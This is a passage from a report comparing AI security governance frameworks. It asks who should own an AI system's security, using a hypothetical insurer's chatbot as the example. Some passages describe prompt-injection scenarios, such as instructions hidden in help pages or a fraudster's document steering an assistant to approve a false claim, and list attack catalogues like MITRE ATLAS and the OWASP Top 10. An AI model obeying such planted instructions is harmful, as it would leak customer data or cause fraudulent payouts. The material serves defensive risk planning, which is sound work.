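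NIST expects most organisations to put the Govern outcomes in place before they start on Map, but it also describes Govern as a function that runs through the other three and needs attention for as long as the system exists. At the insurer, the director of customer service would accept the chatbot's risks before launch and would have to consider them again when an engineer proposed the tool that issues refunds.

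NIST takes a similar view of ordinary information technology. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general list of security outcomes, also has a Govern function. In line with this function, Witte (2026) argues in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST publication, that governance should be central to all risk management activities, so that they fit the organisation's strategy and senior leaders oversee and fund them. If governance were only an opening step, leaders could approve a strategy and then hear nothing about the risks until something went wrong.

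On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI RMF, the SI ("Super Intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the same four functions, and NIST's illustration arranges them in a circle.

The AI RMF is less demanding about ownership than NIST's older framework for federal systems, SP 800-37, which requires one official to accept each system's risk and bars that official from delegating the decision. A company could meet the AI RMF's accountability outcomes by making its executives responsible for AI in general and documenting which teams do what. The insurer's board would then be responsible for all the company's AI systems, including the chatbot, and might not hear about the refund tool until after the first false refund.

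The AI RMF also contains no catalogue of controls, so organisations have to find them elsewhere. Other publishers have drawn up lists to help. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), for example, pairs the opening Govern outcome with three numbered controls from its own catalogue. A company that uses the mapping has to start with an outcome and look up the controls that serve it. But because this outcome is about governance, some of those controls will be policies and assignments of responsibility.

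### A profile for companies that already have a security programme

The draft Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, so it deals only with security. It has a table for each of the framework's six functions, starting with Govern, then Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Megas and colleagues rate the importance of the framework's 106 outcomes for securing AI systems from 1 (high priority) to 3 (foundational).

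| Govern outcome | Priority for securing AI systems |
|---|---|
| Communicate what the system is for and what its known limits are | 1 |
| Identify which business outcomes depend on AI | 1 |
| Set and maintain risk appetite and tolerance | 2 |
| Understand the organisation's mission | 3 |
| Agree on the objectives of risk management | 3 |

These ratings are compatible with agreeing goals first, because Megas and colleagues warn that "foundational" does not mean low priority. They assume the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, and they note beside the outcome on objectives that standard practices apply. The rating of 3 therefore mostly reflects a belief that AI changes little about how a company agrees its objectives. Risk appetite gets a higher rating because they think a company should reconsider it often as threats and defences develop. They call the rating exercise subjective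 because it relies on expert judgement and observations in the field.

Advice that assumes an organisation already has a security programme could mislead a young company. Megas and colleagues suggest that an organisation may address only the high-priority outcomes first. The insurer could do this safely if its directors agreed years ago that customer records must stay private. A start-up with no security programme could follow the same advice and explain its chatbot's limits to every user before anyone had decided what the chatbot must never reveal.

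The draft also gives little detail on what a goal for an AI system looks like. It recommends including AI-specific goals among the objectives, and gives fewer false alarms and faster triage (sorting alerts by urgency) as examples. These are reasonable goals for an AI tool that helps a security team handle alerts, but they would not help the insurer decide what its chatbot has to protect.

NIST is keeping most of the detail on controls in separate documents. It is developing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of controls to particular uses, such as generative AI, predictive AI, a single agent or several agents working together. An organisation has to know what it is using AI for before it can pick the right overlay.

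The Profile is still a preliminary draft. Megas and colleagues took comments on it until 30 January 2026, and ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. The priorities may change, so a company would be unwise to build its AI security plan around them.

### Objectives before risks in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system. OWASP compares its role in responsible AI governance to that of ISO/IEC 27001 in information security. Secure Controls Framework notes that the two standards share a high-level structure, so a company can run them together. ISO/IEC 42001 does not explain how to do engineering work such as training a model or tracing where data came from.

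Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation first works out its circumstances, including whether it develops, provides or uses AI. Top management sets an AI policy and assigns roles. The organisation then sets AI objectives, assesses the risks to them and decides how to treat those risks. As under ISO/IEC 27001, it determines which controls it needs before checking them against Annex A. It must record the result in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risks.

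Of the frameworks here, ISO/IEC 42001 ties goals to controls most closely. It requires the risk assessment to be in line with the AI policy and AI objectives, and treats a risk as something that affects whether the organisation meets its objectives. If the insurer has no objective for customer records, its assessors have no agreed basis for calling a leak a risk. The link is looser in ISO/IEC 27001 because its objectives also depend on the risk assessment, though in practice a company using either standard will alternate between setting objectives and assessing risks.

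The statement of applicability also makes it harder to buy a tool first and find a purpose for it later. The insurer could still buy a prompt filter in December, but it would have to explain to an auditor which risk the filter treats. A determined manager can always write a plausible explanation afterwards, so this requirement discourages careless purchases but doesn't guarantee that the organisation sets a purpose before it buys.

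ISO/IEC 42001 is a weaker guide to AI security in particular for two reasons. Its objectives can concern fairness, safety, privacy or transparency as well as security, so a company could hold a certificate after giving most of its attention to fairness. The roles that top management must assign are for running the management system and reporting on its performance, so the insurer might appoint a compliance manager who cannot switch off the chatbot and has never seen its list of tools. However, the insurer could use Annex A's control on defining AI roles and responsibilities to name an owner for each AI system.

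The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, also begins with purpose in its framework for examiners evaluating how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). The first of the framework's sixteen components is "defined purpose and permitted use", followed by risk classification and human oversight. Governance and accountability come fourth and cybersecurity eleventh, and a chapter of illustrative controls follows all sixteen. The framework is for judging a bank's work, so the order of components doesn't bind the bank. But a bank that expects an examiner to ask what a system is for has a reason to decide this early.

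### Responsibility one threat at a time

The OWASP guidance on AI security cited so far comes from the AI Exchange, a free online guide that more than 170 selected experts help to write. OWASP sums up how to organise AI security in five steps, with the acronym GUARD:

1. **Govern:** find out where the organisation uses AI, assign responsibilities, set policies and arrange training.
2. **Understand:** work out which threats apply, and which controls are the supplier's job.
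3. **Adapt:** extend existing security practices, testing and supplier management to AI.
4. **Reduce:** use less sensitive data and limit what the model can do.
5. **Demonstrate:** collect evidence that the safeguards work.

Govern covers managing AI in general, including risks that don't involve attackers. OWASP also describes a typical first round of governance. The organisation raises attention at board level if necessary, then forms a group of stakeholders and assigns responsibilities. It identifies the relevant laws, surveys its current and planned uses of AI, and evaluates them. After that, it analyses the risks, writes a first policy, and puts the policy into practice through tools and procedures.

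OWASP recommends that organisations wanting the bare minimum start instead with an inventory of their AI, then use a risk analysis to identify the threats, the controls and the people responsible. This order suits unapproved AI, but nobody has clear authority when the organisation finds something like the claims handlers' public chatbot.

Control selection happens in a separate ten-step risk analysis. The insurer might use it to examine the threat that somebody hides instructions in a help page, for example:

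| Step | What the insurer does about the hidden instructions |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify risks | Notes that the chatbot reads help pages, and asks whether an outsider could alter them |
| 2. Evaluate risks | Estimates how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do |
| 3. Treat risks | Chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk |
| 4. Communicate and monitor | Enters the risk in a register, with its severity, plan and owner |
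| 5. Arrange responsibility | Decides which organisation or team must deal with the threat |
| 6. Verify external responsibilities | Asks the model's supplier for evidence that it does its part |
| 7. Select controls | Compares controls by cost, effect and the size of the risk |
| 8. Accept residual risk | Agrees to live with what remains |
| 9. Manage the controls | Monitors and documents them, and prepares for incidents |
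| 10. Keep assessing | Repeats the analysis as threats change |

Responsibility and supplier checks come before control selection because they can affect which controls the insurer needs. If the supplier already filters incoming messages well, the insurer may not need to buy a filter. If the supplier refuses to explain what it does, OWASP says the insurer can accept the risk, add its own protection or not use that supplier.

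But the insurer assigns responsibility for each threat only after deciding how to treat the risk. Somebody must already have chosen at step 3 to reduce the risk instead of accepting it, and OWASP does not specify who. It also does not specify who accepts the remaining risk at step 8, where the guide only addresses "you". The risk register has a place for an owner, but only as a detail of each entry. Step 5 largely divides work between organisations, such as the company that builds the system and the one that hosts the model.

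Working threat by threat helps when different parties are responsible for different parts of a product. A product might use a rented model, a classifier on the company's own computers and a third model that the company adapted itself. OWASP therefore advises recording responsibilities for each component, because a single label such as "the supplier's responsibility" would be wrong for at least part of the product. The disadvantage is that the insurer could have a responsible party for every threat but no accountable owner for the chatbot. Risks that are small enough for each team to accept could together be too great for the company to run the system.

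The Govern step could fill this gap because the organisation assigns responsibilities there before it analyses any threat. OWASP gives "model accountability, data accountability, and risk governance" as examples. If different people hold the first two, it is unclear who must act when the adapted model repeats a customer's details from an old support chat, since each could blame the other. An OWASP group is working on formal processes for assigning responsibility, so this part of the Exchange may become clearer.

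### Quick wins and useless protections

At step 7, OWASP advises the insurer to start with the highest-risk threats and to prioritise cheap controls that bring quick results. This advice affects which controls go in first. It doesn't replace the planning, because the insurer should already know its threats and responsibilities by then.

OWASP recommends that every organisation protect its AI against overuse that makes it unavailable or runs up a large bill, however the organisation answers OWASP's questions about threats. The Reduce step applies almost as widely. An AI model can always be wrong or manipulated, so it makes sense to limit the harm even when nobody can predict the attack. Both recommendations are consistent with the case for setting spending limits and removing unused permissions immediately.

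The AI Exchange also comes closest among these frameworks to warning against starting with tools. Its example is "model inversion", in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from a model's answers. A company doesn't need to defend against this if the training data isn't sensitive. The writer says this sounds obvious, but recalls "many cases of protections in place for threats that effectively don't matter". This is one person's experience, given without figures, and a company could end up with unneeded protections through poor analysis as well as through a hasty purchase.

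OWASP's other example shows more clearly why the goal has to come first. An agent that reads untrusted documents could obey instructions hidden in them. If the company's only concern is that sensitive data might leak, and the system has no way to send data to an attacker, the company doesn't need to treat this risk. But suppose the insurer gave its claims handlers an internal assistant with no connection to the outside. A fraudster's document couldn't make the assistant email records out, but it could still persuade it to recommend paying a false claim. An engineer told only about privacy would dismiss this threat, even though the finance director would want to stop it.

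Defining the purpose first can also show that a system doesn't need AI, and so doesn't need AI security controls. OWASP advises organisations to consider whether AI is the right technology for the problem, because removing an unnecessary AI component eliminates all the AI-related risks. If most of the insurer's customers only want to know when their policy expires, the company could show the date on an ordinary web page. The team that maintains the filter is in no position to decide against using AI, and that decision is much easier to make before the company has signed contracts and announced a launch.

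### Charts of who does what

Two works from 2024 go into more detail about roles. OWASP's *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*, which comes from a separate project on generative AI, asks organisations to draw up a RACI chart for AI and assign responsibility for AI risk. These items are under governance, after the sections on adversaries, threat modelling, inventory, training and business cases. But the inventory section already includes identifying the owners of existing AI tools, so a company would start to learn who owns its tools before it reached the chart.

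OWASP's *Secure AI Adoption and Governance* initiative now builds on the checklist. Its later publications include a guide to setting up an AI security centre of excellence, and COMPASS, which brings threats, vulnerabilities and defences together in one dashboard. The dashboard can help an owner see where to spend money, but the company still has to decide which losses it will tolerate.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit best known for its guidance on cloud computing, published a series of papers called *AI Organizational Responsibilities*. The paper on core security responsibilities covers duties such as protecting training data and managing vulnerabilities. For each duty, it sets out how to measure success, who holds each RACI role, and how to carry out and monitor the work. CSA publishes its catalogue of controls, the AI Controls Matrix, separately.

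These papers are more useful than Google's list of nine groups to a company that struggles to divide up the work. But they start from security duties and then assign people to them, which presupposes that somebody has already decided the duties are worth doing. A RACI chart also allows a different accountable person in each row, so a company may complete the chart and still have nobody who can refuse to launch the chatbot.

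### The complaint that governance stays on paper

Secure Controls Framework gives the opposite advice in a section headed "Start with a Control Foundation, Not a Policy Document". It argues that many companies' AI governance consists of a policy, a risk register in a spreadsheet and an annual supplier questionnaire, and that none of this would hold up after a serious incident. It says most security teams know they need to govern AI but struggle to put this into practice.

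The article proposes a plan for the first 90 days. In the first month, the security chief makes an inventory of AI systems and gives each a preliminary risk level. In the second month, they compare existing controls with a catalogue to find gaps. In the third month, they introduce the most important controls for the riskiest systems and start monitoring. The plan does not include naming an owner or agreeing on goals.

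The publisher has an interest in this advice because it recommends its own catalogue, although companies can use it free of charge. The complaint is still fair, because the insurer could write an AI policy, appoint a committee and complete a RACI chart without changing the look-up function that accepts any customer number. Google and OWASP also set no deadlines for their opening steps, so a company that follows either could spend a long time on them.

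The disagreement is narrower than the heading suggests, though. The 90-day plan begins with an inventory and risk levels before turning to controls. Secure Controls Framework recommends basing the risk level on what a system does, what data it handles and what its outputs lead to, so anyone who rates the chatbot as riskier than a marketing tool has already made a rough judgement about which losses matter most. But the plan lacks a person with the authority to uphold that judgement when people object to the new controls in the third month. Combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone. The insurer could name the director of customer service as the owner on day 1, write two or three rough goals in the first week, and then follow the 90-day plan.

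### The frameworks compared

The frameworks agree that an organisation should know what an AI system is for and involve the right people before choosing most of its controls. They agree much less about ownership, and none of them clearly requires a single accountable owner for each AI system. A company that wants this rule has to add it itself or borrow it from SP 800-37.

The frameworks' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their writers draw on one another's work. OWASP has contributed 70 pages to an ISO/IEC standard on AI security and aligned its own essentials with guidelines from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Google works with NIST on standards, and Megas and colleagues cite the AI Exchange throughout their tables. All three base their advice on professional experience and reasoning, and none compares companies that followed the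 recommended order with companies that didn't.

| Framework | Who must be named | When goals are set | Where controls come | Warning against starting with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SAIF guide | A team from up to nine groups; no accountable owner | Purpose in step 1; risk tolerance is the last item in step 4 | Step 4 | No, only against overlapping tools |
| NIST's AI RMF | Executives and teams responsible for AI risk | Under Map, after roles | Responses under Manage; no catalogue of controls | No |
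| Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues) | Assumes an existing security programme | Under Govern, mostly by standard practice | Mainly in separate overlays | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | People who run the AI management system; other roles through Annex A | Before risk assessment | After risk assessment, with a reason for each | No, but each control needs a justification |
| AI Exchange (OWASP) | General roles under Govern; a responsible party for each threat | No separate step; concerns emerge during risk analysis | Step 7 of 10, with cheap and quick ones favoured | Nearly: it criticises protections against threats that don't matter |
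| OWASP's 2024 checklist | People in a RACI chart; owners of existing tools | Business cases come before governance | Throughout the checklist | No |
| CSA's 2024 papers | People in RACI roles for each security duty | Measures of success for each duty | Alongside the roles; full catalogue published separately | No |

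## Which frameworks start from threats or controls, and what do they say about ownership?

Other guidance starts with attacks on AI systems or the measures that stop them. Its writers are mostly security engineers and researchers. When they started, around 2019, they had noticed that hardly anyone in industry knew how to defend a machine learning model, and this worried them more than the lack of clear owners for AI security.

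### The interviews of 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine learning systems from deliberate attack. The researchers, all from Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's infrastructure, who in some organisations were the same person. Most of the organisations were large, and 22 worked in fields such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity, where one might expect above-average security.

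Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 (88%) said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28 (89%), perhaps because it adds three government bodies that didn't give a usable answer. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

Many interviewees also assumed that someone else was responsible for security. Security analysts often believed that popular toolkits for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, were already hardened against attack. The researchers attributed this to the analysts' experience with ordinary software, which they expected large companies to test before release. Ten organisations rented machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. All 28 organisations said the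 security of AI mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

Two of the answers concern goals. One bank had a rough goal, to protect the client and employee information in its models, but no plan for meeting it. An engineer elsewhere accepted that attackers can fool any system and wanted to know the worst possible outcome. The engineer could learn from a list of attacks what an attacker might do to the model, but the damage depends on what the organisation uses the model for.

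Siva Kumar and colleagues drew a technical conclusion, listing twelve gaps that include the need for a searchable repository of attacks, secure coding rules, better logs, and red teaming (having a friendly team attack the system to find its weaknesses). The list doesn't include the lack of an accountable owner. But the researchers don't report asking who could accept a risk, so their study can't show whether these organisations lacked owners as well as tools.

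The study predates chatbots like the insurer's, left out start-ups, and drew mostly on organisations in the United States and Europe. It inspired a new round of interviews in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). That paper also cites a study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, who found that practitioners had low awareness of these threats because they prioritised making their systems work.

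### Catalogues of attacks

Microsoft had already written guidance for its own engineers, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). It is a reference for security design reviews, in which engineers look for weaknesses in a planned product. The first half lists questions for data scientists and security engineers to discuss together. They start by assuming that an attacker has poisoned the training data, then consider how they would notice. The second half covers eleven threats, with defences and usually a severity rating.

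Some ratings depend on what the system contains. Marshall and colleagues rate model inversion as "important" by default, but "critical" if an attacker could recover sensitive or personal data. The insurer's engineers therefore couldn't rate this threat to their chatbot until somebody told them what was in the old support chats.

Marshall and colleagues assign only one threat, membership inference, to a particular department. In this attack, someone works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. They class it as a privacy issue and expect the privacy team to lead the response. Staff therefore know whom to call about that threat, but the guidance doesn't give anyone authority over the whole system. It supplements Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the company's process for building secure software, so its first readers already had a process to fit it into, which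 an outside company may lack.

In October 2020, soon after the interviews, Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, released a repository of attacks called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, so that security analysts wouldn't have to learn a new structure. The partners renamed it ATLAS in spring 2021, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*.

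Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) called a framework of attackers' techniques "the first step" in helping security teams defend machine learning systems. This need not conflict with naming an owner first, because Microsoft was writing for security analysts, who normally have no power to appoint a product's owner. The framework may well be the right first step for them.

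MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) now sorts attacks into 16 tactics, or attacker goals, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, and each technique has a maturity label ("feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized"). ATLAS lists mitigations separately. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including JPMorganChase, Lloyds and Siemens helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

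Suppose the insurer's security analyst uses ATLAS to think about a fraudster who hides instructions in a help page. ATLAS lists prompt injection, misuse of an agent's tools and data leakage as separate techniques, and the analyst could trace the attack from one to the next. One mitigation is to restrict an agent's use of tools once untrusted text has entered the conversation. MITRE suggests blocking automatic tool calls or asking the user to confirm them, and says the degree of restriction may depend on the consequences. But customers are also untrusted, so this mitigation applies to every conversation the chatbot has. Blocking the look-up function each time would make the chatbot useless, and asking for confirmation wouldn't help when the customer is the attacker. Somebody at the insurer therefore has to decide which look-ups are harmless enough to allow.

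MITRE doesn't assign owners to its mitigations. Each entry lists the phases of a system's life in which the measure applies, and whether it involves policy, AI engineering or ordinary cybersecurity. MITRE comes closest to addressing ownership in an entry on red teams, added in July 2026, which recommends reporting findings to risk owners among others, assigning each finding to a responsible owner and retesting the system after the repair. A company can follow this advice only if it already has such owners.

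OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications is a shorter kind of catalogue. OWASP (2024) describes it as a community effort that began in 2023 to draw attention to security issues specific to AI applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers, gives the ranking in the 2026 edition:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or independence than the system needs)
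4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and retrieves documents)
10. Improper output handling

Each entry has attack scenarios and mitigations. The ranking is for applications in general, so one company's risks may come in a different order. For example, excessive agency has risen from sixth place in the 2025 edition to third, but the insurer's chatbot has only one tool, which looks up policies. False promises about payouts could cost the insurer more, although misinformation is only seventh.

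Leaving owners out of a catalogue makes sense. MITRE knows how prompt injection works, but it can't know that the insurer's marketing department writes the help pages or that its director of customer service can switch the chatbot off, so anything it wrote about owners would have to be very general. Techniques also change every month, and a company wouldn't want to reassign ownership that often.

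MITRE (2023) expects people to use ATLAS to learn about realistic threats, assess their systems, run red-team exercises and report attacks. One ATLAS case describes an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. An analyst could use a case like this to convince a sceptical director that attacks on AI are real. ATLAS also gives teams a shared vocabulary. The consultancy Thoughtworks says in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that, in its experience, teams without one often overlook security risks or treat them as a box to tick.

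### Assets before attacks

*Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, more recent guidance on threat modelling from Microsoft, tells teams to "start with assets, not attacks", and counts users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions among those assets. It also tells teams to ask what the system should never do. An answer such as "never reveal another customer's records" is close to a security goal.

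Other writers have made the same change. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) proposes working up from critical assets, and contrasts this with frameworks that analyse individual attacks on a particular product. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* also begins with what a team must protect, though it still refers readers to the 2019 guidance for applications that handle sensitive data.

Microsoft also objects to ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service, so a low likelihood per interaction can be misleading. The multiplication still works if the likelihood covers a whole year. Suppose the insurer's chatbot answers 2,000 messages a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking a record. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^730,000, or about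 52%. But few managers who hear "one in a million" will do this calculation, which is a practical reason to follow Microsoft's rule of prioritizing risks by impact and using likelihood only to shape the response.

This rule makes the owner more important, because the business has to judge the impact. Microsoft also advises teams to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm, rather than accept the risk by default. At the insurer, that could mean dropping the planned refund tool after marketing has announced it. Microsoft calls threat modelling a shared responsibility across engineering, product and design, but doesn't specify who decides when those groups disagree.

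### Government guides to a system's life cycle

Governments have mostly organized their guidance by the stages of a system's life. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) with partner agencies in other countries. Its four parts cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

Before the first part, the agencies discuss the responsibility of companies. They want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, who often can't inspect the components. The insurer could quote this in negotiations with its model supplier. Inside an organisation, the first task under secure design is to make staff, including system owners and senior leaders, aware of the threats. The second is to model the threats to the system. The agencies assume that a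 system has an owner and don't make appointing one a separate task.

The US National Security Agency led the work on *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), with other agencies from the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* is for organisations that run AI systems developed by others, and it supports setting ownership and goals before choosing technical controls better than the 2023 guidelines do. Its first recommendations concern governance of the computing environment where the AI system will run. The organisation should check that the system is within its risk tolerance, document the threats and its acceptance of risk, and identify each stakeholder's role and accountability. It should also require the developer to provide a threat model. Recommendations on architecture and on hardening the configuration come afterwards.

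An insurer that followed this guide in order would know its risk tolerance and roles before it changed any settings. But it would still have several accountable stakeholders, and might not have one person who is accountable for the whole chatbot.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to the end of the system's life. ETSI based its standard on them. The first principle is to train staff about threats to AI. The second comes before most of the technical measures and says that an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must document the business problem it wants to solve, along with the security risks. The third covers threat modelling and risk management.

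The fourth principle, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", is about building systems so that people can oversee them, for example by making outputs easy to check. It does not tell organisations to name an owner. The Code and the ETSI standard are more specific about who does the work, because they assign each requirement to developers, system operators or data custodians. The insurer is a system operator, and also a developer because it adapted the model. It could use the requirements to list its duties as a company, but would still have to decide which of its managers can refuse a launch.

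### Controls first and governance last

The SANS Institute's guidance comes closest to a list of protections. Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*, which SANS aligned with the OWASP AI Exchange, sort their advice into eight categories:

1. Conventional security controls
2. Data minimisation and obfuscation
3. AI supply chain management
4. Data and model engineering controls
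5. Limits on model behaviour
6. Handling of the model's inputs and outputs
7. Monitoring
8. Governance, risk and compliance

Abugharbia and colleagues list restrictions on who can use the model first, then protection of its parameters and data, and governance last. Under governance, they suggest setting up an AI governance board or giving the job to an existing one, partly to ease stakeholders' concerns. They also recommend policies that guide staff towards safe AI tools, because they consider a ban on AI unrealistic and easy to bypass. They don't ask for an accountable owner for each system.

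However, a company has to work on the eighth category while it uses the other seven, because that category includes testing models regularly, tracking changes in the law and making decisions based on risk. Abugharbia and colleagues drew up the first category so that organisations could bring AI into their existing information security management system. If that system follows ISO/IEC 27001, top management has already assigned responsibilities and set criteria for accepting risk. The guidelines therefore suit such a company better than a start-up that hasn't assigned responsibilities.

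Some of the controls also depend on a goal. Abugharbia and colleagues warn that guardrails, the rules for what a model should avoid, are fallible, so they advise making sure the model has no access to information it should never disclose. This matches the insurer's decision to restrict its look-up function. But an engineer can't follow the advice without knowing what that information is. They also recommend human approval for "high-stakes decisions", and someone has to specify which decisions those are.

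### The AI Defense Matrix

Zeltser and Yu's *AI Defense Matrix* has eight rows for types of asset, such as AI models, training data and the identities of AI agents. Its six columns are the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, from Govern to Recover. Each cell contains a kind of control, an objective or a type of tool. They intend the matrix for finding gaps, assigning ownership and selecting controls. Yu also contributed to the SANS guidelines, and the matrix includes a table that matches its rows to a later version of them.

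The instructions tell users to start with Govern, to understand the current state of ownership, risk appetite and policy. Users then mark each cell as covered, partial or absent, and plan how to close the gaps according to their priorities. A company could also write an owner in each relevant cell, but the instructions don't require it.

The row for agent identities would apply to the login the insurer's chatbot uses to call its tools. The first two columns below follow Zeltser and Yu, and the others show one way the insurer might fill in the row.

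| Function | Entry in the matrix | What the insurer might do | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Identity policy and authorisation standards for agents | Decide what the chatbot's account may do | Director of customer service, advised by the CISO |
| Identify | Inventory of agents and other non-human accounts | List the chatbot's login and any left over from testing | IT department |
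| Protect | Limited capabilities, short-lived credentials | Allow only the look-up function, with a login that expires quickly | Software engineers |
| Detect | Monitoring of behaviour and of changes in authorisation | Raise an alarm at 400 look-ups an hour | Security monitoring team |
| Respond | Revoking credentials, isolating the agent, ending sessions | Cancel the login, which takes the policy look-up offline | IT department, with the director's advance permission |
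| Recover | New identity for the agent | Issue a new login once the director agrees to a restart | IT department |

The exercise exposes small gaps. For example, the insurer may discover that it has an alarm but nobody who can cancel the login at night. The exercise also shows that assigning an owner to every cell is not enough. The IT department can own the Respond cell and know how to cancel the login, but stopping the service affects thousands of customers, so IT needs permission from someone accountable for that effect.

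Zeltser and Yu drew the rows partly around teams, merging two types of asset into one row when the same team defends both with the same tools. This makes a row easier to assign if the company's teams match the ones they had in mind, but the insurer's don't. The "runtime AI data" row covers customers' questions, retrieved documents and stored conversations, which at the insurer belong to the product team, marketing, legal and customer service. The insurer would have to split the row or choose one person to coordinate it.

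The matrix can also encourage unnecessary purchases. Zeltser and Yu suggest that vendors map their products to its cells and treat cells with little coverage as opportunities. A buyer may assume that it needs a product to fill an empty cell, even if the risk is small. The insurer writes little of its software with AI, for example, so it could leave most of the row for AI-generated code empty. Zeltser and Yu allow for this by telling users to close gaps according to priorities, which an owner has to set.

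### Whether the order of chapters is an order of work

These documents order their material on different bases. OWASP ranks risks, MITRE's tactics largely follow the stages of an attack, and SANS groups measures by type. None of these is a sequence for a defender to follow. The government guides are closer to one, because an organisation designs a system before deploying it. Even so, the 2023 guidelines put incident-handling procedures under deployment, and a sensible company would start planning for incidents sooner.

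Some readers will still start on page one, especially in a small company without a security specialist. For each framework, the table lists the first step they would take and the most specific advice on roles they would find.

| Guidance | First thing to do | Advice on roles |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2019 guidance (Marshall and colleagues) | Ask how the team would notice poisoned data | The privacy team handles one threat |
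| ATLAS (MITRE) | Look up techniques that fit the system | Red-team findings go to responsible owners |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Check the application for prompt injection | No owners for the risks |
| 2023 guidelines for secure development | Make staff and leaders aware of threats | Providers take responsibility for their customers' security |
| 2024 guide to secure deployment | Check the computing environment and risk tolerance | Each stakeholder has a role and is accountable for it |
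| UK Code and ETSI standard | Train staff about threats to AI | Separate duties for developers, operators and data custodians |
| SANS guidelines (Abugharbia and colleagues) | Restrict access to the model | A governance board for AI |
| AI Defense Matrix (Zeltser and Yu) | Review ownership, risk appetite and policy | Assign ownership, by a method the company chooses |

Most of these first actions would do little harm if nobody had settled ownership or goals. The company can restrict access to the model immediately, for example. Training staff about threats may also help it find an owner for the chatbot, because a director who understands prompt injection is more likely to see why the chatbot needs one. The risk comes further down the list. By the fourth SANS category, the insurer would be paying engineers to train its model to resist attacks, when it might not yet have decided whether a false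 payout is worse than a leaked address.

### Why specialists may prefer to start here

Security engineers can often act on a technique or a control without asking permission. If the insurer's engineer reads that the chatbot should have as few tools as possible, they can remove an unused one the same afternoon. But they can't appoint a director as owner, so a guide that opens with this task gives them nothing to do until someone more senior has read it.

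Many attacks on AI systems don't involve the model. Marshall and colleagues wrote in 2019 that attackers still found it easier to compromise the software underneath a model than the model itself. Microsoft found that attackers combine familiar methods such as phishing with attacks on machine learning. An engineer who has seen this will want to fix known weaknesses in passwords and software before attending a workshop on goals, and will usually be right to do so.

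A catalogue can also improve the goals by helping the owner think of losses other than leaks, such as the runaway bills that OWASP lists under unbounded consumption. It therefore makes sense for the analyst to bring a short list of plausible attacks to the first conversation about goals.

This preference can lead analysts to measure success by how many items on the list they have addressed. An analyst who has addressed nine of the ten OWASP risks appears to have done 90% of the work, even if the tenth is the only one that could bankrupt the company. MITRE's maturity labels help a little, since the analyst can set aside techniques that nobody has yet used in a real attack. But the labels are based on what attackers have done elsewhere, so the analyst still has to ask the director which losses the company could not bear in order to find the techniques that matter most to the insurer.

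## Who should own the security of an AI system?

Most frameworks leave each company to decide who may accept or refuse an AI system's risks. The insurer has several plausible candidates to own its chatbot's security, and they would make different decisions. The CISO would quickly see how a fraudster could abuse a new tool, while the director of customer service would know how many customers would be stuck on the phone without it. Defining what an owner has to be able to do makes the candidates easier to compare.

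### What an owner needs

Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) present the Hourglass Model in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. They worked with companies to develop this scheme for governing AI, and tested it with a large Finnish financial firm. Laws, ethical principles and pressure from stakeholders enter at the top of the hourglass. In the narrow middle, the organisation turns them into a strategy and a risk tolerance, which staff apply to individual AI systems at the bottom.

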